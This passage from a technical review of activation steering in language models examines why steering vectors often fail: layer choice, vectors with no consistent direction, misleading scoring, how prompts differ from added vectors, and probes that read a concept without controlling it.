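Robertson and colleagues found that agreement marks a good layer, so it is hard to see why a wide spread should, and the evidence that it does is thin. Nguyen and colleagues tested five models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on six personality tasks, steering one, two or three layers at once. They report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, but they count the better of two TopoSteer versions each time. The standard version alone won seven, lost seven and tied one. When only one layer was steered, the two larger Qwen models hardly responded to any method, and a randomly chosen layer did about as well as the best one.

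Nguyen and colleagues got somewhat better results with W2S-Multi, which tests candidate layers on labelled prompts and learns which layers suit which input. It averaged 81.25%, compared with 78.90% for TopoSteer, but took about twice as long. Geometric scores like these can help in choosing where to begin a search, but a low score is poor evidence that a layer won't respond.

### Whether the vector has a direction to capture

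A difference of means always produces a vector, even if the examples have no direction in common. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun looked for ways to recognise such vectors from their training data. Braun used 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's personality and conduct, and steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13. Braun then measured how much steering changed the difference between the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour and its score for the other answer.

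Steering had larger effects and pushed fewer questions the wrong way when a behaviour's individual training differences pointed in roughly the same direction as the vector. Differences that pointed in different directions partly cancelled when averaged. For the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences were about twice as long as their mean, and for the least steerable they were more than four times as long. If all the differences had equal length, ratios of 2 and 4 would correspond to average pairwise cosines of about 0.25 and 0.06.

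Braun also measured how well the steering direction separates the two classes of training activations. After projecting them onto the line through the two means, one can compute

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the means of the projected values and s₊ and s₋ their standard deviations. For bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, a cut halfway between the means would misplace about 31% of the activations at d′ = 1 but only 2% at d′ = 4. Behaviours with a higher d′ were again easier to steer and more reliable.

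Better training examples did not solve the problem. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, with and without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. Vectors for the same behaviour could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind of prompt was consistently better. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind were usually hard with the rest. The number of examples did not explain the failures either, since a vector from 150 pairs was usually almost the same as one from 500. Braun concludes that a single fixed direction is too simple for some behaviours.

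However, all of this comes from one layer of one model. Low agreement at layer 13 could mean that the behaviour has no consistent direction, or that it has one at another layer. Robertson and colleagues found that alignment changes a great deal with depth, so the second possibility is serious.

A different direction at the same layer might also work. Braun fitted linear classifiers to the activations, and they separated the classes almost completely even for the least steerable behaviours. This is weak evidence that a better steering direction exists, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train each classifier. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, and with that many dimensions a linear classifier can separate nearly any 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

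Sometimes a vector contains something specific that the experimenter did not intend. Nguyen and colleagues describe a case in which each training pair appends "Yes" and "No" to the same question. If "Yes" is the answer that shows the behaviour, the difference contains a component t for "Yes" as opposed to "No", and otherwise it contains −t. If b is the average contribution of the behaviour itself and p the share of questions where "Yes" shows the behaviour, the mean is

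v = b + (2p − 1)t

The answer component cancels when p = 0.5, but 0.4t remains when p = 0.7. The vector then pushes the model towards "Yes" on every question, including those where "No" would show the behaviour.

### Behaviours that did not respond

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested 40 datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat and found many behaviours they call unsteerable. This result is the usual counterexample to the view that steering is mainly a search problem, but the search was narrower than Bas and Novak's summary suggests. Tan and colleagues tried all the layers on a separate set of questions, found that nearly the same layer was best for many datasets, and then used layer 13 for Llama and layer 21 for Qwen throughout. They varied the strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured steerability as the slope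 of the line relating strength to the model's preference for the desired answer.

In several datasets, the vector pushed almost half of the inputs in the wrong direction. Behaviours that were hard to steer in Llama also tended to be hard to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so the cause is probably not peculiar to one model. Tan and colleagues suggest that the datasets may be too small or too low in quality, that the behaviours may not lie along a line in activation space, or that one label may cover several separate behaviours.

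A layer shared by all datasets may miss a behaviour that has a narrow peak at another layer. The range of strengths was also smaller than that of Robertson and colleagues, who went up to 4.5 times the difference of means. But if a vector pushes half of the inputs the wrong way, only a different layer or vector could help. A larger α would push those inputs further in the wrong direction, as long as the response is roughly linear.

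Robertson and colleagues, unlike Tan and colleagues, found that the useful layers vary by concept. This may be because their tests differed. Tan and colleagues scored the choice between two answer tokens, while Robertson and colleagues scored free text of up to 256 tokens. Multiple-choice questions require the model to turn a preference into a letter or a "Yes". If the model does this at about the same depth each time, the same layer will look best for very different behaviours.

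The two papers agree more about the hardest behaviours than their conclusions suggest. Both report cases where a single vector works for some inputs but not others. Robertson and colleagues call such concepts expensive and Tan and colleagues call them unsteerable, but the distinction makes little practical difference to an experimenter with a fixed budget if steering still performs well below prompting after a long search.

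### Adding the vector at the wrong tokens

The experimenter also has to decide which tokens to steer. Tan and colleagues added the vector at the last token, where the model produces its answer. Robertson and colleagues added it at every token of the reply, as did Vo and colleagues. This choice alone can determine whether steering works, because the model computes the first token of a reply from the activations at the last token of the prompt. If the experimenter steers only the generated tokens, the vector can't affect the first one, so steering would have no effect at any layer or strength in a multiple-choice test that scores that token.

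In longer replies, steering only the generated tokens can work, as it did for many of the 20 concepts and for the owl preference. But this leaves the prompt's entries in the key-value cache unchanged, and every new token still attends to them. If a user mentions a headache in passing, a model prompted to be a doctor may already process that word differently when it reads the message. A vector added only during the reply doesn't change that processing, so it might produce medical vocabulary without making the model respond to the headache. Adding the vector at the prompt tokens too changes their keys and values in every layer above ℓ, so this should be tried before a null result is attributed to the choice of layer.

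### Effects that scoring invents or hides

Even with a good vector at the right place, the scoring can mislead. Suppose a test accepts answers only in a fixed format, and the model is right 70% of the time but uses the format in only 80% of its replies. If correctness and format are independent, its measured accuracy is 56%. A vector that only made the model use the format every time would raise measured accuracy to 70% without making the model right more often. A vector that raised the share of right answers to 80% but lowered use of the format to 70% would leave measured accuracy at 56%, hiding a real improvement. Tan and colleagues found a related problem in practice. In many datasets, the models were easier to steer towards the desired answer when it was "Yes" than when it was "No", or when it carried one letter instead of the other. They had balanced the training examples, so more careful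 averaging would not remove this bias. A test in which the desired answer is always "No" could miss a vector that works well when it is "Yes".

Keyword counts also fail to separate a change in preference from damage to the text. When Vo and colleagues applied the vector built from owl and neutral prompts at layer 26, the share of replies that mentioned owls was 0.657 at dose 225 and only 0.137 at dose 300. The share fell because the stronger push damaged the text so badly that the replies no longer matched the search pattern, not because the preference for owls weakened. Even at dose 225, when GPT-5.5 graded a sample of replies with the condition hidden, it rated about 97% of those that mentioned owls as degraded. The keyword count and the quality grade therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether steering worked.

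A count of zero also needs checking. In a related test of finetuned models, Vo and colleagues found no owls once they removed the system prompt. Someone read 15 of these replies and agreed with the keyword count on all of them, but a sample that small means the count could still miss the preference in up to 20% of cases. The number of prompts matters too. Zero owls in 300 replies from the original model puts its rate below about 1.3%, but if none of 20 prompts produces the behaviour, the true share could still be as high as 16%.

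Many experimenters use a language model as the judge, which avoids rigid patterns, but different judges score on different scales. Robertson and colleagues scored the same Gemma 3 27B replies with three judges. The average concept score was 59.2 with Gemma 3 12B, 47.7 with GPT-4.1 mini and 40.1 with Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. With a pass mark of 50, the average score would pass under the first judge and fail under the other two. The judges ranked the settings in largely the same order, so comparing layers under one judge is safer than comparing a score with a fixed threshold. The best setting still sometimes depended on the judge, and for 4 of the 20 concepts it was different under all three.

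The way an experimenter combines the ratings can also hide an effect. In their search, Robertson and colleagues averaged the concept and coherence ratings. A fluent reply with no trace of the concept, rated 0 for the concept and 100 for coherence, then gets about 50 points, the same as a reply rated 60 for the concept and 40 for coherence. For the comparison of judges, they multiplied the two ratings and divided by 100, which gives 0 for the first reply and 24 for the second. Reporting the two ratings separately avoids the problem.

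## How does a prompt act in ways that one added vector does not?

Even with a good layer, a suitable strength and a clean vector for the doctor persona, steering works differently from the instruction "answer as a doctor". The instruction's keys and values stay in the cache at every layer, and each token of the reply attends to them, whereas the vector is added at only one layer.

### From the instruction to the reply

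For each reply token, an attention head compares the token's query q with the keys and gives every available position j a weight

a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d)

where k_j is the key at position j and d is the number of entries in it. The head's output is the weighted average of the values:

o = Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, use these standard equations to compare prompting with steering. The equations also give the instruction's contribution. Let π be the share of the total weight that falls on the instruction tokens, o_instr the weighted average of their values, and o_rest the weighted average over all other positions. Then

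o = o_rest + π(o_instr − o_rest)

The head would output o_rest if the instruction were removed and everything else stayed the same, so the last term is the instruction's effect on this head. The effect differs from token to token because π depends on the query. For example, a head might put 40% of its attention weight on the instruction where the reply is about to turn from sympathy to advice, and 1% in the middle of the word "paracetamol" (both figures are invented).

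Each layer's queries, keys and values depend on how the instruction changed the output of the layers below, so the instruction's effects build on one another. If the instruction comes before the user's question, some of these effects reach the reply through the question tokens.

### The accumulated effect and the local effect

Heyman and Vandeputte treat prompting as a kind of activation steering that the model performs on itself. They take a reply that the model wrote under an instruction and run that reply through the model twice, with and without the instruction. The reply's wording is the same in both runs, so any difference at a reply token comes from the instruction.

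The accumulated effect at layer ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ in the run with the instruction minus the activation in the run without it. This is the natural change at that layer and token, and it includes everything that layers 1 to ℓ did with the instruction.

The local effect is what layer ℓ alone adds by reading the instruction. To measure it, Heyman and Vandeputte feed layer ℓ the reply's activations from the instructed run, but put activations from an uninstructed run in place of the instruction's own. They subtract the result from what layer ℓ produces when the instruction is there. It follows from the two definitions that

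accumulated effect at ℓ = local effect at ℓ + what layer ℓ makes of the accumulated effect at ℓ − 1

The last term is mostly the earlier change, which the residual stream carries upward, plus any difference this change makes to layer ℓ's own computation.

Ordinary steering adds the same vector αv at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte state two assumptions under which the accumulated effect would have this form. The first is that the effect at each token i lies along a single direction z, so it equals c_i z. The second is that the effect has the same size at every token, so c_i is constant.

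The equal-size assumption is false in the models examined. In Llama-3.2-3B, at layer 16, an instruction to be sycophantic strongly changed the activations at some reply tokens and hardly affected others. Other models and traits showed the same unevenness. The effect was strongest at sentence markers and at points where a sycophantic reply would start to differ from an ordinary one. Layers where the instruction affected many tokens also alternated with layers where it had almost no local effect beyond the first few tokens of the question.

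Even if both assumptions held, steering at one layer would not usually be equivalent to the prompt. A perfect vector at layer ℓ reproduces the prompt's accumulated effect up to that layer. In the prompted run, however, the layers above ℓ still attend to the instruction, which is absent from the steered run. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that a one-layer replacement can be exact only if the prompt has no further effect through later layers.

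The layers that experimenters choose in practice fit this account. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier work on persona vectors had picked for steering was the last one with a large local effect, or the one just above it. The accumulated effect also began to level off around there. (This presumably refers to its size relative to the activation, since its absolute size kept growing in later layers.)

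### A worked example

A made-up example shows how this can produce a null result. Suppose attention reads the doctor instruction at layers 8, 16 and 24, and each time adds 1 unit of a "doctor" signal to the residual stream. The three contributions point in the same direction and nothing erases them, so the prompt produces a total of 3 units. The model answers as a doctor if the total is at least 2.5 units at the last layer, so the prompt works.

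The experimenter now removes the instruction and adds a vector equal to the change that the instruction naturally produces at one layer. Layers 16 and 24 add nothing because the instruction is no longer in the prompt.

| Layer steered | Natural change there | Total at the top | Doctor persona? | Enlargement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 | no | 2.5 times |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | no | 1.25 times |
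| 26 | 3 | 3 | yes | none |

The vector has the right direction in every row, and the signal is present at all three layers in the prompted run. The test fails at layers 12 and 20 only because the prompt has not yet had its full effect by those layers. Shih and colleagues saw little effect when they copied in a natural-size activation at one layer, and so did Xu. Their results fit the layer-12 row, but other explanations fit them too.

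In this example, steering at several layers can count the same contribution more than once. Adding the local effect, 1 unit each at layers 8, 16 and 24, gives the correct total of 3. Adding the accumulated effect at layers 12, 20 and 26 gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, because this counts layer 8's contribution three times and layer 16's twice. Patching does not have this problem, since each copied activation replaces the activation already there instead of adding to it.

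The problem is worse when the prompt's effect varies between tokens. Suppose the prompt produces a change of 3 units at layer 26 on one token in ten and no change on the other nine. A difference of means averaged over the reply then has a length of 0.3, which is far too little at the token that matters. To reach 2.5 units there, the experimenter has to scale the vector up about 8.3 times, which also adds 2.5 units to the nine tokens that the prompt would not have changed. The persona may then appear, but with damaged text.

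Real layers are not this simple. They respond nonlinearly, and an enlarged vector can set off computations that the natural one would not.

### Letting the strength vary by token

To get closer to what a prompt does, Heyman and Vandeputte replaced the constant strength with one that depends on the activation:

h′ = h + α λ(h) z, with λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

The vector z gives the direction, and λ, which uses a learned vector w and number b, sets how much of z is added at each token. Training uses replies where the prompt had succeeded. One version minimises the gap between the steered activations and the prompted ones, and another maximises the probability of the prompted reply.

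The table shows scores from 0 to 100, averaged over three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the strength of each method until the text was as coherent as it was under prompting. Every steering method in the table except the difference of means was trained to match the prompted activations.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
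| One layer, constant, difference of means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, constant, trained | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, token-specific | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, constant | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, token-specific | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength by token raised the one-layer scores by 9 to 25 points. Steering at every layer with constant strength raised them by 35 to 41 points, and also varying the strength by token made little further difference. For these traits, steering at only one layer seems to have lowered scores more than treating all tokens equally did. Part of the gain from steering at every layer may come from extra flexibility, because the all-layer methods train a separate vector for each layer.

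When Heyman and Vandeputte allowed coherence to fall to 80, token-specific steering at one layer scored higher than prompting on both Llama-3.1-8B (98.8) and Qwen (83.3).

The pattern was different for instructions about format. Heyman and Vandeputte used IFEval, a benchmark where a script checks whether a reply follows its instruction. The steering methods below were trained to maximise the probability of the prompted replies. The figures are percentages of instructions followed.

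| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| One layer, constant | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| One layer, token-specific | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| All layers, constant | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| All layers, token-specific | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

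In Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B, adding a constant vector at one layer had no effect, but adding a token-specific vector at the same layer made the model follow more than half of the instructions. This is probably because many format rules matter at only a few tokens, such as the start of a heading. An experimenter who tried only the constant vector would have found no effect, even though intervening at that layer can control the behaviour quite well.

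Prompting still did best in two of the four models, by a clear margin in Gemma-2-9B. Some of its advantage comes from instructions that contain a number, such as "include two sections", because a single vector for "sections" can't express the number. When the five instruction types that take such arguments were excluded, the all-layer token-specific method beat prompting in three of the four models. For several other types, training barely reduced the gap between steered and prompted activations. Heyman and Vandeputte take this as a sign that a single direction cannot capture what the prompt does in those cases.

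On *AxBench*, which is scored from 0 to 2, prompting had beaten the existing steering methods. The all-layer token-specific method scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. When steering was limited to a single layer, the best scores were 0.618 and 0.903, and in the 9B model a constant strength did as well as a token-specific one.

### Where persona directions arise

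Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found that the persona direction settles rather suddenly, though it might be expected to take shape gradually if prompts act at many layers. They computed difference-of-means vectors for six personas, such as "humorous" and "passionate", before and after the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The direction of the persona vector drifted in the lower layers, turned sharply when the attention at layer 20 of Qwen, or layer 14 of Llama, added its output, and then stayed nearly constant through the remaining layers.

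A persona vector built at layer 12 of Qwen may therefore be an accurate average for that layer and still point in a different direction from the one in the upper layers. Below the turning point, real models seem to differ from the worked example, in which every contribution lay along one line.

Izawa and colleagues also steered the output of each attention and feed-forward part separately, by adding 2.5 times that part's own persona vector. This strengthened the persona substantially only in the attention layers where the direction turns (except for hallucination in Qwen, where the effective layer was 19). Within those layers, three attention heads contributed most across all the personas, and steering these heads alone raised the persona scores.

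This is good evidence that a few heads matter a great deal, but weaker evidence that nothing else does. The push at each part was a multiple of the change that the persona prompts make there, so a larger push might have worked where that change is small. The result is also consistent with the local effects that Heyman and Vandeputte observed at many layers, because an instruction can alter the activations at many layers while the average persona direction takes its final form at one.

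In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persona prompt moves activations along directions already known to steer part of the same behaviour. They studied three aspects of empathy in replies to people in distress: acknowledging feelings, interpreting the person's situation and asking questions about it. For each aspect, they built a difference-of-means vector at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Adding each vector raised the score for its own aspect in all three models.

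They then gave the models persona prompts such as "You are a cynical person" and compared the activations with those under "You are a person". If Δ is the average shift for a persona and P projects it onto the space that the three empathy vectors span, the share of the shift that lies in that space is

‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

The share averaged between 2.6% and 3.1% over ten personas in the three models. Yet the personas changed the empathy scores considerably. The cynical persona lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by up to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 2.

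The 3% is a share of the entire persona shift, which includes vocabulary, tone and everything else that makes a cynic or an engineer sound different. Much of that has nothing to do with empathy. Three random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would capture about 0.07% on average, so the empathy vectors capture roughly 40 times as much as chance. The comparison also mixes different kinds of activation, because Ha and colleagues took the vectors from the last token of existing replies but averaged the persona shifts over all the tokens of new replies. Each persona wrote its own replies, so some of the shift is due to different wording. Heyman and Vandeputte avoided this by running the same reply under both prompts.

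A second measurement supports the main conclusion better. Direct steering in Llama and Mistral changed both the empathy score and the activation's alignment with the vector for acknowledging feelings. Most persona prompts changed the score but moved the activation much less along that vector. So a prompt can change how empathetic a reply is largely by means other than moving the activation along this vector, and a vector that steers empathy well may not reproduce a persona's effect on empathy.

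### Changing one token instead of adding an instruction

The differences so far might suggest that an added vector can never do what an instruction does. Zhu and Zhu prove that at a single attention head it can. Suppose the prompt gains one extra token p, with attention weight a_p and value v_p, and that the last token before it, t, has weight a_t and value v_t. Without p, the head would give the same output if t had

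weight a_t + a_p and value (a_t v_t + a_p v_p) / (a_t + a_p)

because both sums in the attention formula would then be the same as before. With invented weights of 2 for t and 6 for p, the altered token would need a weight of 8 and a value made up of one quarter v_t and three quarters v_p.

The experimenter can't set the weight and the value separately, since both depend on the same activation. Zhu and Zhu's theorem therefore requires a direction that changes the token's key in a way this query responds to, but leaves its value unchanged. The experimenter can then choose one part of the added vector to produce the right value, and use this direction to correct the weight.

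The theorem assumes that the query and the rest of the context are fixed. A different reply token has a different query, which changes a_t and a_p and therefore the vector needed. Zhu and Zhu show that one vector remains exact for a certain family of queries, and that for other queries the error is at most proportional to their distance from that family. Longer prompts tend to shrink the family. The vector needed also differs between heads and between layers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that one could look for a separate vector at each layer, but they do not claim that steering and prompting are equivalent for a whole model.

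The experiments test a looser idea called Prefix Steering, which adds an ordinary steering vector only over a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control that comes from steering every token, with less damage to the model's general abilities. Sometimes steering a single token was enough. Prefix Steering also affected the format of final answers that came after a stretch of reasoning.

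Steering applied only briefly can keep affecting the output in two ways. The altered token's keys and values stay in the cache at every layer above the steered one, and later tokens attend to them much as they would to an instruction. Steering also changes the first words of the reply, which then become part of the context. A vector added at one layer can therefore work partly through the same mechanisms as a prompt, although it leaves the cache at lower layers unchanged.

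### One layer or several

*PIVOT* (Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for steering several layers. It steered Qwen3.5-9B towards seven tutoring moves, such as giving a hint or asking a student to explain a step. The method learns vectors for twelve layers together, every second one from 6 to 28. For comparison, the study also steered layer 20 alone, with its vector enlarged to match the total size of the twelve. Steering twelve layers produced the intended move more often for all seven moves (p < 0.001 for each).

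Fawzi and colleagues also removed the vectors from a few layers at a time. Removing those at layers 6 to 12 lowered performance on six of the seven moves. Removing those at layers 14 to 20 lowered it on three, and removing those at layers 22 to 28 lowered it on none. The comparison with layer 20 is therefore weaker than it looks, because that layer is outside the group that mattered most. A single vector at layer 8 or 10 might have done much better. The enlarged vector may also have been too strong for any one layer. The removals don't show what a layer could do with a vector trained for it alone, because these vectors were trained to work as a set.

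The depth pattern is the reverse of the one for the owl preference, which responded only in late layers. This may be because a tutor's move affects the plan of a whole sentence, while expressing the owl preference takes only one word.

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) got mixed results from steering all layers. They finetuned small sets of added weights for three styles: heavy use of analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They then estimated how each layer's activations change as those weights begin to take effect, and used the average change as a steering vector. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed a requested style, averaged over the styles and their combinations.

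| Model | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0 | 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5 | 35.4 |

Mistral's decline came mainly from analogies, which fell from 16.6% to 0.3%, while bullet points hardly changed. The two columns differ in their vectors as well as in the number of layers, because Kunda and colleagues used weights trained at all layers for the all-layer test and weights trained at the one layer for the one-layer test.

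The papers may disagree because they obtained their vectors differently. Heyman and Vandeputte trained the vectors for all layers together, as did Fawzi and colleagues, so each vector could adjust to the others. Kunda and colleagues instead computed each layer's vector as an average change, without tuning the vectors to one another. In the worked example, adding the accumulated effect at three layers gave 6 units instead of 3, and preventing this would require some form of coordination between the vectors. Steering more layers therefore helps when the vectors are suited to one another, but can otherwise do harm. Success from steering several layers is also weak evidence that the behaviour depends on many layers, because several small pushes may just damage the text less than one large one.

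### Prompting and steering as changes to one belief

Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put more weight on what the two methods share. In their model, a language model's behaviour depends on how strongly it favours some hidden concept, such as "these replies come from a doctor". Examples in the prompt supply evidence for the concept, and steering changes the prior, meaning how likely the concept was before any evidence. By Bayes' rule,

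log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(strength of the evidence)

Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 99 and each example in the prompt triples them. Five examples then multiply the odds by 243 and raise the probability from 1% to 71%. A steering vector that multiplies the prior odds by 243 has the same effect on the belief, and so do three examples combined with a vector that multiplies the odds by 9. The effects of the examples and the vector add when measured in log odds.

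The belief model explains why steering and prompting can produce such similar replies, and why they can reinforce each other. When Heyman and Vandeputte combined the format instructions with token-specific steering at one layer, accuracy rose above that of the prompt alone in all four models, for example from 66.8% to 83.2% in Gemma-2-2B. But the belief model describes only the total effect, not which layers produce it. In the worked example, 2.5 units at layer 12 and three separate units from an instruction would both count as a strong belief in the doctor concept. The belief model is also compatible with a null result at layer 12, since this vector may not have changed the belief enough.

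Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that prompting and steering differ inside the model even when their outputs look alike. With a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, there are only finitely many prompts, and each produces a single activation at a given layer and position. These activations are isolated points in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a steered activation would have to land exactly on one of them to match a prompt's.

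Researchers have proved that steered activations almost surely don't match prompted ones, meaning with probability 1 over the random weights from which training starts. The result covers steering vectors that are random or computed as differences of means. Even if an experimenter builds a vector to force a match at one token, the steered and prompted activations almost surely separate again at the next.

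Mishra and colleagues supplement the proof with tests on three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations succeeded on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they then chose the nearest ordinary token at each position, they recovered the exact original prompt in most cases, and the model responded to it as it normally would without steering. In another test, worked examples in the prompt changed the model's behaviour much as steering did, but moved its activations further from the steered ones.

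The theorem covers only exact matches. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to an activation would also leave it matching no prompt, but the reply would not visibly change. The proof therefore does not refute Bigelow and colleagues' claim, which is about behaviour. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches for later work.

Heyman and Vandeputte measured how closely steering reproduces a prompt's effect on activations. They divided the distance between the steered and prompted changes by the length of the prompted change, so 0 means a perfect copy and 1 means no closer than a run without steering. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, constant steering at one layer scored above 1 at the layer where they added the vector, and fell below 1 only in later layers. The all-layer token-specific method, which they had trained to reduce this kind of error, did far better. From layer 10 onwards, it matched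 the original instruction's activations more closely than a differently worded instruction for the same trait did.

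## Can a layer contain the information and still not respond?

Suppose a linear probe at layer 16 distinguishes doctor prompts from other prompts 99% of the time, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction doesn't change the replies. Both results can be true because a layer can carry information that later layers don't respond to.

### Why readable information may have no effect

The information may be a by-product that no later layer uses. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, may have found an example in Gemma 3 4B. People tend to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett used 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an account was open or settled, and took the difference between the mean activations at layer 18 as a direction. This direction also separated open from settled accounts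 in new prompts. They then steered the model along it while asking for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. Steering towards "settled" at strength 50 raised the average wager by about 7 francs, but steering towards "open" at the same strength also raised it, by about 12. The median change was zero at every strength.

Gemma may make little use of the difference between open and settled accounts. When Walsh and Barkett asked it directly to label the accounts, it was right only 52% of the time, although some of those prompts repeated the instruction by mistake. They steered only layer 18, so another layer might respond.

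Steering can also fail because it comes too late or too early. If layer 10 has already turned the doctor instruction into a plan for the reply, the instruction may still be readable at layer 16, because the layers in between don't necessarily erase it. Changing this leftover signal won't change the plan if the plan lies along another direction or at other tokens. In the early case, the activation at layer 16 may show only that the instruction mentioned a doctor, while the layers that choose words respond to a signal that layer 22 builds from the instruction tokens. Changing a reply token at layer 16 would not change those instruction tokens.

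A difference of means can completely miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. Suppose two numbers in the activation have the same sign for a doctor, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and opposite signs for a layperson, (1, −1) or (−1, 1). If each combination is equally common, both groups average (0, 0), so the steering vector is zero. A readout that multiplies the two numbers would still identify the persona every time.

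Even when the information is linear, the best direction for reading it may be a poor one for steering. In another invented example, a noisy number and a clean number both average +1 for a doctor and −1 for a layperson. Within each group, the noisy number has a standard deviation of 2 and the clean one 0.1. Later layers use only the noisy number. If the two vary independently, the best linear classifier weights each number by its difference in means divided by its variance, which gives 2/4 and 2/0.01, a ratio of 1 to 400. Moving one unit along the classifier's direction therefore changes the noisy number by only 0.0025, compared with 0.71 for one unit along the difference of means.

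*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) makes a similar point about real models: its probes predict, early in a model's written reasoning, whether the final answer will be correct, but the direction they find may not be the best one for steering. A direction can also overlap with computation the model needs for the task. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors on medical questions, estimates this overlap at 88% of the signal in its contrast. Erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The probe's confidence on a question was uncorrelated with the effect of steering on that question (r = −0.002).

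### Reading a layer with the model's own output matrix

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a way to tell in advance which layers will respond. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a middle layer's activations and needs no training. For N prompts, each with a correct next token tᵢ, the logit-lens accuracy of layer ℓ is

A_lin(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ 1[argmax(W · norm(hᵢ)) = tᵢ]

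Here hᵢ is the activation at layer ℓ for prompt i, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output matrix W, and argmax picks the token with the highest score. The bracket equals 1 if that token is correct and 0 otherwise.

The comparison is with a nonlinear readout. Billa trained a small two-layer network f to correct the activation before the output matrix reads it:

A_mlp(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ 1[argmax(W · norm(hᵢ + f(hᵢ))) = tᵢ]

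The gap A_mlp − A_lin is meant to measure information that is present but not yet in a form the output matrix can use. The two accuracies together define three regimes.

| Nonlinear readout | Logit lens | Billa's interpretation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The layer does not represent the concept yet | No steering method works |
| High | Low | The concept is present but not aligned with the output | Difference of means fails, but a nonlinear method might work |
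| High | High | The concept is aligned with the output | Difference of means works |

The predictions assume that the readout C, made up of norm and W, is roughly linear, so that for a steering vector d

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

Adding d should make the desired token more likely if C(d) gives that token a high score, but not if C(d) favours unrelated tokens.

Billa tested this mainly on Gemma-2-2B, whose layers run from 0 to 25, with five families of prompts that each have a one-token answer.

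| Family and example | Model's accuracy | Best logit-lens accuracy | Best nonlinear accuracy | Nonlinear accuracy passes 0.5 | Logit lens passes 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence: "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," | 77.8% | 0.711 | 0.954 | layer 1 | layer 19 |
| Arithmetic: "2 + 5 =" | 65.7% | 0.686 | 0.904 | layer 11 | layer 21 |
| Geography: "Paris is the capital of" | 60.1% | 0.280 | 1.000 | layer 7 | layer 22 |
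| Word transformation: "The opposite of hot is" | 62.3% | 0.512 | 0.647 | layer 19 | layer 18 |
| Analogy: "hot is to cold as big is to" | 71.6% | 0.451 | 0.629 | layer 20 | layer 17 |

Logit-lens accuracy was zero for all five families up to layer 15. Billa writes that the nonlinear readout exceeded 0.7 for every family at that layer, but in the paper's tables, word transformations and analogies did not reach 0.7 at any layer. So only the other three families are evidence that information can be present but unaligned in the middle of the model.

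Billa steered toward one answer in each family, such as "Spanish" for geography, by adding the difference of means between prompts with that answer and prompts with other answers. At layer 13, the middle of the model, this raised the probability of the chosen answer by at most 0.006 in any family. At the best layers, all between 22 and 24, the increase ranged from 0.084 to 0.350. The analogy vector came from only three prompts with the chosen answer and the word-transformation vector from only four, fewer than the ten Billa recommends.

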